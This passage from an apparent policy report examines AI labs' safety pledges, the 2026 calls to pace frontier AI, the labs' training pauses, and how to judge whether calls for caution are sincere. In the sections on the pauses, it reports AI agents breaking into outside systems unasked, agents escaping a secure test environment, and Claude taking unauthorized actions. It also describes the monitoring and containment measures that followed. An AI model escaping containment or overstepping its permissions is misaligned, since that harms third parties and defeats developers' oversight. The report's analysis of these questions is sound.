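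Revisions have also become more frequent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions from September 2023 to May 2025, then five between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Anyone relying on the policy therefore has to keep checking which version is in force. Frequent revision isn't a fault in itself, since the DNA guidelines caused problems by changing too slowly.

### If a rival goes first

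Other companies had already made their promises depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, covers dangers such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. When OpenAI updated it in April 2025, it added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

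Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this line. If every company may relax its safeguards when a rival does, the least careful company can lower the standard for all of them. The third limit also becomes easier to meet as standards fall, because one more poorly protected model adds little to the total risk once several are available.

Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which covers Google DeepMind's models, is vaguer. Google warned that some safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection", and that its approach might change as it learned more, but it did not say that it would relax anything in response to a competitor. A company can cite such a warning if it later does less, without following any of the procedure that OpenAI promised. OpenAI's clause is better for outsiders because OpenAI would at least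 have to announce what it was doing.

Anthropic's policy also had an exception, in a footnote, from October 2024. It allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

Whether such clauses are reasonable depends on the type of danger. If anyone can already get help with a weapon from one company's model, another company's filters protect few people. But if the fear is that a model will escape its developers' control, each additional model adds its own risk, and a rival's carelessness is a poor reason to add another. As worded, none of these clauses treats the two dangers differently.

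### "Not a safe AI company"

Criticism of Anthropic became much louder on 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signers declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff. They also said it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center pointed specifically to Anthropic's February decision to drop unilateral pauses.

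More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86*, the Center's own newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, three mathematicians who had won the Fields Medal, and Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute. Other signatories were George Church, who had signed the 2015 appeal on gene editing, and Bill McKibben, who had wanted a moratorium on nanotechnology. The founder of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up.

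The signers are so varied that they are hard to dismiss as one faction, but their variety also limits what their signatures show. Someone who wants AI to go faster can object to one company's power without wanting that company to pause. Some signers have businesses that compete with Anthropic or favour a different model of development. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, now runs another AI company. Such signers deserve the same scrutiny as an AI company that asks its rivals to slow down.

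The charge that AI labs quietly weakened their pledges can be checked without trusting anyone's motives. Anthropic did weaken its pledge in February, when it replaced a promise to pause with a plan that has non-binding goals. But it announced the change openly, in a long post that listed the failures of its own policy.

Anthropic had answered similar criticism in September, after a departing researcher accused it of "gambling with our lives". A spokesperson claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and said the company had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company also cited its testing and the Responsible Scaling Policy. Its safeguards may be stronger than its rivals' and still be inadequate, and critics say it weakened the policy it cited. Mowshowitz (2026) gave a more mixed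 judgment in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* a few weeks before the statement, writing that one can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

### Which promises lasted

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Release GPT-2 in stages (2019) | Small, since it was not a product | OpenAI completed the release |
| Add level 3 safeguards when needed (2023) | "Reasonable", by Anthropic's account | Anthropic added them in May 2025 |
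| Various bans on military use | Lost defence work | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed them from 2024 to 2026 |
| Pause if safeguards fall behind (2023) | Possibly the company's place at the frontier | Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026 |
| Stop competing with a careful rival (2018) | The chance to build AGI first | Untested, and absent from OpenAI's 2026 principles |

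The military bans were unconditional, but they lasted no better than the conditional promises. Tegmark said of them, "Boy oh boy has that changed" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

Companies kept the promises that were easy to keep, and they have either withdrawn the harder ones or not yet had to act on them. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, and the people who made the promises may have been sincere. But no frontier lab is known to have stopped work because a condition it had announced in advance was met. When OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, it was responding to a security incident. In 1974, biologists stopped their own work before asking others to join them, so nobody had to guess whether the biologists themselves would stop.

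Anthropic says that its promise, since withdrawn, pushed it to build better safeguards sooner, because it had to meet the policy's requirements before launching a model. If so, a promise to stop can speed up safety work even if no lab ever stops. Anthropic's new roadmap is supposed to create the same pressure through public grading. Missing a goal now causes the company some embarrassment, whereas under the old policy it could have delayed a model's launch.

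California, New York and the European Union have also begun to require by law that the largest developers publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic credits the voluntary policies with helping to shape those rules. But the requirement to publish a framework does not oblige a company to include a promise to pause, and Anthropic dropped its own promise after California had passed its law.

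## The 2026 calls to pace frontier AI and what the labs did

Under the promises AI labs had made in advance, each company decided for itself when to slow down, while its rivals might carry on. In the summer of 2026, people inside the labs began asking for a way to slow all the labs together. Several lab leaders soon agreed publicly, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their own work. Over the same months, both companies kept releasing stronger models, and Anthropic's progress appears to have sped up.

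### The employees' statement

The "Pacing the Frontier" statement of 28 July argues that the world may need a way to slow AI development. The leading AI companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and if they succeed, AI could improve faster than people can understand or control it. But competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has built the tools to slow everyone at once. The signers asked only that the US government support work on those tools.

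The statement's website lists 1,171 signers, slightly fewer than the press first reported. They include Amodei and four of his Anthropic co-founders, as well as the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, a newer AI company. Some of these people could have slowed their own companies without asking a government, but they cited competitive pressure. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the situation to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, the Thinking Machines chief scientist, wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

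Others signed with reservations. One signer, quoted in *Pacing the Frontier – why the labs suddenly want a brake pedal*, considered deliberate pacing heavy-handed and possibly unnecessary, but thought it "cannot be safely invented in the middle of a crisis". This signer also wanted any system to be based on evidence rather than arbitrary thresholds. Another, from OpenAI, was unsure what form the tools should take, or whether automated AI research was the right thing to slow. OpenAI itself said that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company wanted to help build the mechanism.

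People who disagreed about whether to slow down could therefore agree to prepare for a slowdown, but this left the hardest decision, when to use the tools, to others.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

In early September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in an essay called "An Alien Mind". According to Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*, he wrote that labs may need to slow development as AI does more of the research and monitoring becomes less reliable. A delay gives slow safety work time to catch up. But if stronger models are also harder to monitor, developers may lose a safeguard they already have, and the extra time helps only if they use it to find a replacement.

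Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Until then, Anthropic's strategy had been to build AI carefully, succeed commercially and so push its rivals to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". He now thought this was not enough, for two reasons.

The first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly, Amodei wrote, because AI was helping to build its own successors. He thought this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second reason was that AI agents at several companies had broken into outside computer systems during the summer without being asked to. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that equally misaligned agents with greater abilities could do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth within 6 to 12 months. He did not present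 this as a calculation. He also asked every frontier company to act as though the worst incident, OpenAI's, had been its own.

He still thought that the six-month pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense. For any pause, he asked what people would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant extent, so he thought that studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 can do these things, and he called them an almost endless gold mine of insight. He thought researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them even a year or two more before AI reached critical levels of capability.

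In terms of the earlier model of delay, Amodei was saying that safety work would have achieved little in 2023 but could achieve a lot now. That is plausible for research on the models themselves, but less convincing for laws, treaties and verification methods, which people could have started developing while models were weak. The July statement said such tools did not exist. Amodei himself listed time for public deliberation among the benefits of pacing, and starting three years earlier would have given the public that much more time.

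### Three steps and who agreed to them

Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of *embedded evaluators*, who are outside assessors, continuing access much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
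3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever other companies did. Outside assessors often see only a finished model, but embedded evaluators would also examine how a company trains its models, report incidents and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

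This step makes a slowdown easier to verify, but it doesn't slow anything by itself. An evaluator with full access could accurately report that a company was moving faster than ever. Unlike bank supervisors, who work for a regulator with legal powers, these evaluators are invited by the company, which could presumably ask them to leave. Voluntary evaluation is therefore only a partial answer to Karpf's question of whether anyone should let the AI industry police itself.

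Altman replied the same day that he too thought the industry needed to pace the frontier, and that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. He promised "we will do the same" on employee-like access for evaluators, as quoted on Manton Reece's blog (2026). Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had also agreed publicly by that night, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, had dissented two days before the essay appeared. A slowdown would probably reduce Nvidia's sales of AI training hardware without giving it the extra safety research that the labs wanted.

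Agreeing that the industry should pace itself required little of the endorsers, because it did not commit anyone to a speed. Altman's promise about evaluators, however, was specific enough for people to check later.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Amodei later wrote that it advocated steps similar to his first one across the industry. The accord gave embedded evaluators official support, but it was voluntary, so companies could legally refuse them. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with its own embedded evaluators.

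### Why he still rejects a halt

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei argued against stopping or pausing AI development altogether, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely.

The argument depends mostly on the third reason. Someone who thought nobody could build AI safely would see no gain in reaching it first and wouldn't expect the benefits to arrive. Amodei is confident because he thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz granted that careful safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, leaving aside their economic and social effects. But it doesn't follow that they will work for systems far more capable than people, so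 that claim needs an argument.

Mowshowitz also objected to the "race to the top" strategy. Amodei acknowledges that it works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Anthropic therefore has a reason to stay ahead even while it asks everyone to slow down. In a footnote, Amodei adds that a company not in the lead can still raise standards, though less powerfully. This supports Mowshowitz's case, because Anthropic could give up some of its lead without abandoning the strategy entirely.

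Lifland, who thinks making AI safe will take many years, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to allow time to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the negotiations failed, and then as slowly as he could without losing to China. So he, like Amodei, fears that an authoritarian state will develop powerful AI first.

#### What he would put into law

The second essay also outlines a law for frontier AI. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models, and the law would require embedded evaluators. It would also block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds if safety and security have not improved to match.

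The most original part is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei points out that banning all use of AI in AI research would be impractical, because AI companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. He suggests a waiting period to separate such uses from the extreme case, in which a model builds its successor, which builds another, with no person understanding what is happening. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve the capabilities of later ones. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

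An advantage of this rule is that nobody has to decide whether a particular model is dangerous before the wait begins. Someone would still have to decide which models are significantly more capable, and evaluators would need to see what a company's researchers were doing with them. Lifland called the idea promising and also supported compulsory risk assessments, testing and evaluators. But he would rather cap the computing power that companies can use for AI research than set capability thresholds.

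### What OpenAI and Anthropic slowed

OpenAI slowed down first. On 7 August it said it would slow work on Astra, an unreleased model, until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks under the company's Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had committed in this framework to pausing development at that level while it worked on further protections.

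The same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training, in which a model tries tasks and software rewards good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while the company tested its safeguards on smaller runs. The company had also stopped some research in which models could run code or reach the internet. Much of the work on Astra had to wait until OpenAI could move it to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

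OpenAI said that the Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra had together made this more urgent, so the pause partly fulfilled a conditional commitment. It is the closest any frontier lab is known to have come to stopping because of a condition it had set in advance. Some Astra training continued under the strictest security, so OpenAI slowed the model's development without halting it. Still, it acted on evidence it called preliminary, when it could have kept working until it had proof.

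The new safeguards may slow OpenAI for longer than its two-week pause did, because they use computing power for as long as the monitoring continues. The company estimated that its expanded monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If the total supply is fixed, that leaves 1/1.2, or 83%, for the monitored work, which is like losing two months a year. The effect on the whole company would be smaller because OpenAI does not monitor everything in this way, and the 20% figure varies a lot between types of work.

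The first pause also ended too soon. In late September OpenAI paused training again, after its agents escaped a secure test environment the previous weekend (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The improvements it had made after the first escape had not been enough. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, describes training and testing models offline, using the company's strongest models to look for ways out, and resuming frontier training behind stronger defences. The second pause shows that OpenAI was willing to stop again, but also that it had wrongly judged itself ready to resume in August.

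#### Anthropic's turn

When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some of its work after incidents of its own and resumed most of it under new safeguards. Anthropic's confidence in August therefore looks misplaced.

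Fortune (2026) reported in September that the company had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. In the same article, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He added that companies still seemed to lack serious controls to prevent such incidents.

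Anthropic's largest step, announced in the second essay on 30 November, was to delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Pretraining* is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text and other data. In a paragraph quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei explained that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security for the next generation of models than it had at the time. No particular incident prompted the delay.

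Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical employees at Anthropic moved from making models more capable to alignment and other projects. Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period after training each model that advances the frontier. Lotz (2026) adds in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei counted paused model launches among the company's voluntary measures.

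Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause even if rivals did not, so no such promise was in force when it delayed a model. This counts against the cynical view that a company will slow down only if it has promised to. But Anthropic also chose the length of the delay and will decide in January whether it has met its own standard. Amodei says the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied.

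| When in 2026 | Company | What it slowed | What went on |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks; its largest planned run for longer | Smaller training runs and some work on Astra |
| Summer | Anthropic | Some training, after its own incidents | Most of the paused work had resumed by 1 September |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training, after a second escape | Training resumed with stronger containment |
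| November to January 2027 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Other research, and sales of existing models |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones, for 14 days | Other uses of the new model |

Neither company stopped all of its research, and none of the measures bound a competitor.

### What carried on

Anthropic invited researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review internal data and interview staff. In findings published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the speedup came from AI's help with the research (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). A well-specified task has a clear goal that someone can check, so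 progress on vaguer work may have been slower.

Five days later, in a filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. This is a cautious way to apply a threshold because it doesn't wait for proof. Anthropic therefore told investors it expected AI to speed up its research in the same month that it told the public it was slowing down.

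The two statements are compatible, since a company that could work three times as fast as before might limit itself to working twice as fast. But a reader who heard only that Anthropic was slowing down would have wrongly thought it was working more slowly than before.

Labs also kept releasing new models. In November Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. In Anthropic's own comparison, Fable 5.2 did work at least as good as a human professional's on 41.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so on about 21%. OpenAI had slowed Astra in August, but the model was on the market by the autumn, and by December a later version of it was the company's strongest public model.

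Anthropic's share sale raised $81 billion, and the shares rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Other news may have moved the price, and investors may have liked the idea of a careful company. But a rise that large would be surprising if investors had expected the delay to seriously damage Anthropic's business.

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* had promised concrete policy proposals for pacing "soon" that would combine joint action by the labs with help from governments. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

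They proposed two principles, which *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes. The limits on how smart superintelligence becomes should be "evolving", and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. OpenAI suggested tracking progress with *perplexity*, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text.

Downes considered this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little unfair, because a limit that rises slowly would still slow development. But somebody has to set the first limit and decide how fast it may rise, and the principles leave both open. The second principle resembles the labs' earlier conditional commitments, except that it would apply to everyone.

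### How much slower anything became

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, so by this standard Anthropic took a real risk unless its rivals were delayed too. OpenAI's own pauses had delayed it, so Anthropic may have lost less ground than the comparison suggests.

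Measured against the speed of progress, the delay is small. Suppose a company improves its models at twice its former speed and then stops completely for h weeks of the year. Its average speed, compared with the old one, is

2 × (52 − h) / 52.

When h is 6, this is about 1.8. A company that stopped all work for six weeks would still have improved its models almost 80% more over the year than it used to, and it would have to stop for 26 weeks to return to its former pace. This rough calculation assumes steady progress, and METR's estimate covers only one kind of task. The calculation also overstates the effect of the delay, because Anthropic postponed only one stage of training for one model and continued other research.

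Lifland's group used a model of AI progress to estimate the effect more carefully. They found that postponing the pretraining by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is presumably this small because researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, and the later training run benefits from what they learn.

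The 14-day wait did better in the same model. If Anthropic kept to it as AI took over more research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60 to 90-day wait that Amodei wants in law would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model.

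These numbers are medians from very wide ranges, and Lifland's group wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. Even so, the group had no obvious motive to rate the 14-day rule, which other critics had mocked, so much higher than the delay that made headlines. The higher rating makes sense because the 14-day wait recurs with each new frontier model and directly affects how AI speeds up AI research.

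In September, Amodei hoped to gain a year or two. By these estimates, the steps Anthropic has taken on its own would gain a few weeks at most. The wait he would impose on everyone is four to six times as long as the one he has accepted for his own company, which gives some idea of how much he thinks a company can reasonably do by itself.

#### What outsiders cannot check

Nobody outside Anthropic can be sure that the delay slowed the company even that much. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether there was any way to tell, suggesting that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and might have planned to spend the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. In that case, the announcement would describe the company's normal schedule. Another commenter thought a fake delay would be hard to hide because an employee would probably expose it. This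 is a reasonable point, since hundreds of AI employees have been willing to sign public statements, but it depends on someone noticing and being willing to take the risk.

Checking the claim would require at least the training schedule from before the decision and a record of how Anthropic used its computers between November and January. The announcement that more than 100 people had changed jobs also leaves out details needed to judge it. The change matters more if they were a large share of the staff working on capabilities and Anthropic doesn't replace them.

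OpenAI's August pause is somewhat easier to believe, because the company described in detail which work it had stopped and which had resumed. It also said that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures for either. A company has some reason to exaggerate what it gave up to be cautious. But in the same post OpenAI made the unflattering admission that its earlier monitoring had not covered all the training runs in which models used tools.

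Embedded evaluators could answer some of these questions, since a person with an employee's access could see a schedule change. In its review, for example, METR saw enough to estimate Anthropic's speed, and concluded that the company's August risk report had understated how much its progress was accelerating. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. That is a legitimate worry for a company that wants the field to slow down. However, the public then has to rely on METR's word, which is more credible than Anthropic's but can't be fully checked by anyone else.

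## Telling sincere caution from self-interest

Outsiders who can't measure how much a lab has slowed down often argue instead about why its leaders want to. The argument is hard to settle because at least six motives can lead an enthusiast to ask for delay:

- *Fear of the harm itself.* Robert Pollack, who telephoned Berg in 1971, feared that bacteria carrying a tumour virus's genes would spread cancer.
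- *Feeling answerable for one's own work.* John Glass had spent much of 20 years on synthetic cells when the arguments about mirror life began to make him feel ill.
- *Fear of an accident that would discredit the field.* Companies that treat patients with gene editing could lose public support if somebody else's edited baby came to harm.
- *A wish to forestall outside regulation.* Fouchier admitted that he and his colleagues worried about a government stopping their work.
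- *Standing with recruits and the public.* In his November essay, Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice.
- *Advantage over rivals.* A company that is ahead can keep its lead more cheaply if everyone slows by the same amount.

People usually call caution sincere when it comes from fear of harm and cynical when it comes from the pursuit of advantage, but mixed motives are harder to label. A doctor who fears a scandal may be thinking both of her career and of the patients who would lose a treatment if the public turned against it.

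### Bootleggers and Baptists

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle explained how people with very different motives end up supporting the same rule. In 1976 he had joined a US government council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting businesses to welcome his efforts to remove the costly ones, but some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed.

Yandle's example was the laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they had no competition while the bars were shut. Yandle thought such arrangements worked best when there was a real public concern to address. Alcohol did do harm, so the presence of a bootlegger is not evidence that the Baptists are mistaken.

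Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers were different people, but in an AI company one person can have both motives. A chief executive may fear a disaster and also notice that the remedy would help his company. Noticing this doesn't make the fear false, though it may affect which remedies he finds convincing, perhaps without his realising it.

The terms of a proposed slowdown can reveal more about its supporters' motives than their speeches do. Someone who mainly fears the harm should want to stop the most dangerous work, including their own. Someone who mainly fears regulators should prefer a brief, visible pause, and someone seeking an advantage should prefer a rule that burdens rivals more.

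### Four tests

No test can prove what a person's motive is, but some actions are more likely from a sincere advocate than from a self-interested one. If a is the chance that a sincere advocate would act in a certain way, and b is the chance that someone who cared only about their own advantage would do the same, then

odds of sincerity afterwards = odds beforehand × a / b.

An action is good evidence of sincere caution only if self-interested people would be much less likely to take it than sincere people. In an invented example, an observer starts out thinking that a company or scientist is equally likely to be sincere or self-interested. If 90% of sincere companies and 80% of self-interested ones would sign a statement in favour of safety, a signature raises the chance of sincerity only from 50% to 53%. If 50% of sincere scientists and 5% of self-interested ones would give up a promising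 experiment before anyone had threatened to stop it, doing so raises the chance from 50% to 91%.

**Did the advocate give something up?** A sacrifice is the strongest evidence when the advocate chose it and did not expect to recover what they gave up. Even then, it shows only that they valued restraint, not their reason for valuing it. Fouchier gave up a year of experiments he insisted were safe because he wanted time to persuade people.

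One test is whether the proposal would also bind the proposer. This identifies people who want only their rivals to slow down. It is less useful for judging a leading company that proposes the same limit for everyone, because an equal delay leaves that company in front. A company in third place that proposed the same rule would be giving up more.

**Did the advocate hold the view before they could profit from it?** If so, the view probably has a source other than profit. But people can also change their minds for good reasons. Axios describes Altman as a leading proponent of faster AI who was shaken by the Hugging Face break-in, which he said was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". His caution is new, so it does badly on this test, but a sincere person might well have reacted the same way.

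If people without a financial stake also prefer slower progress, financial interest can't be the only reason to hold that view. Their agreement is better evidence about whether the view is reasonable than about why a particular executive holds it. People without a stake may also know less about the technology.

The table applies the tests to each case, with one telling fact for each.

| Case | Telling fact | Cost borne | Binds the proposer | Held before it paid | Shared by people without a stake |
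|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Berg put off his own experiment in 1971 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Largely |
| Gain-of-function research | Fouchier held back even work that NIH did not fund | A year's work | Yes | No, a government halt already seemed possible | Yes, and many wanted more |
| Early nanotechnology | Drexler published his warnings in 1986 | Little offered | Only in theory | Yes | Some, though many chemists saw no danger |
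| Heritable gene editing | The groups behind the 2025 moratorium call work mostly on somatic cells | Little | Barely | Unclear | Many did |
| Mirror bacteria | Adamala turned against a project she had won money for | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frontier AI | Anthropic put off training its next model | Some, but hard to measure | Yes | Fear of AI, yes; wish to slow it, no | Yes, in opinion polls |

Berg and Adamala do best on these tests, because both acted before anyone was threatening to regulate them and gave up work they had wanted to do. The gene-editing groups do worst, but their technical reasons for caution are good, so a poor result doesn't refute a proposal.

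Amodei says he was working on AI's risks in 2016, long before Anthropic existed, which is good evidence that he did not invent the fear to sell a product. But he thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, and he asked for a slower pace only in 2026, when his company was ahead. The reasons he gives for the change may be the real ones, but his early concern about risk can't show that he would have wanted a slowdown if his company had been behind.

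### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a technology investor who was the White House's chief adviser on AI until March 2026, has made the best-known case against Anthropic's motives. In October 2025 he accused co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to the technology journalist Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. Albergotti judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking". Sacks has also said, in March 2026, that Anthropic might have acted for ideological reasons, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site that shares his dislike of the company's policies.

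Regulatory capture can work through the cost of compliance. Suppose a safety law costs every company $20 million a year. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, puts Anthropic's annualized revenue in August 2026 at about $65 billion, so Anthropic would spend 0.03% of its revenue on compliance, while a company with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%. Sacks predicted that an agency to approve models would create long queues, like those at an American vehicle licensing office, and put the United States at a disadvantage to China.

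Amodei replied in a post on X that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. He pointed out that SB 53, the California AI law Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He also wanted any pacing to apply to the very best models and not to companies catching up, and said this "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs".

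This answers the simplest version of the charge, because the company with $100 million in revenue would be exempt. The exemption does not entirely remove the advantage of size, since a company with revenue just above $500 million would still pay 130 times as large a share of it as Anthropic. Kahn accepted that large firms find compliance easier, but noted that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules.

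Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence for Sacks. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington*, Palazzolo and Efrati reported that the two companies wanted to make sure "lagging competitors like Meta and SpaceXAI" also had to comply with federal rules on frontier models. Neither rival is a small startup, and a dangerous model is no safer when a lagging company makes it. Still, the lobbying is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise not to constrain companies that are catching up. He may want every company tested but only the leaders slowed, and an outsider would need to see the lobbying documents to know.

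The critics' interests deserve the same attention. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) noted that Sacks and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy Silicon Valley technology circles. In July 2026, 235 companies signed a letter defending open-weight models. The signers included Nvidia and Amazon, which had commercial reasons to want AI widely used. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) lists OpenAI as a later signer. But days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described OpenAI as warning policymakers about the risks of such models. The two positions may be compatible, but it is hard to tell from the signature what OpenAI wanted.

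### Sacks's dare

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks responded to Amodei's September essay by telling the two companies to slow down without waiting for the government. He argued that they were the frontier, so if they did not want superintelligence, the easiest course was "for you to agree not to build it". He objected to two things he thought they wanted in return. One was an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, "so you can form a cartel". The other was an approval process that would replace product liability, under which companies pay for harm their products cause.

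People who share little of Sacks's politics were also suspicious. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, argued that the American companies really feared competition from one another and from China. An agreement to train models less often could save each company billions while protecting its sales. One benefit of coordinated pacing, according to Amodei's essay, is that it would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

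The best evidence for Sacks is that the labs had already slowed some work without anyone's permission. OpenAI had paused parts of its training after the Hugging Face break-in that July, and Anthropic later paused some of its own. The companies could also talk to each other, and OpenAI's head of policy said they had been working together on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). But discussing safety is legally different from agreeing to limit what each company makes, and Amodei asked for help only with the forms of coordination that the law makes difficult.

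The dare is also a poor test of sincerity, because refusing it fits either motive. A leader who truly feared AI but expected less careful rivals to take over would refuse to stop alone, and so would a leader who cared only about money. Accepting the dare in full would have been strong evidence of sincerity, and Anthropic's delay that November was a partial acceptance.

Amodei's position on liability has moved close to part of what Sacks demanded. In his second essay, as Mowshowitz quotes it, Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability. He still thinks liability alone is not enough.

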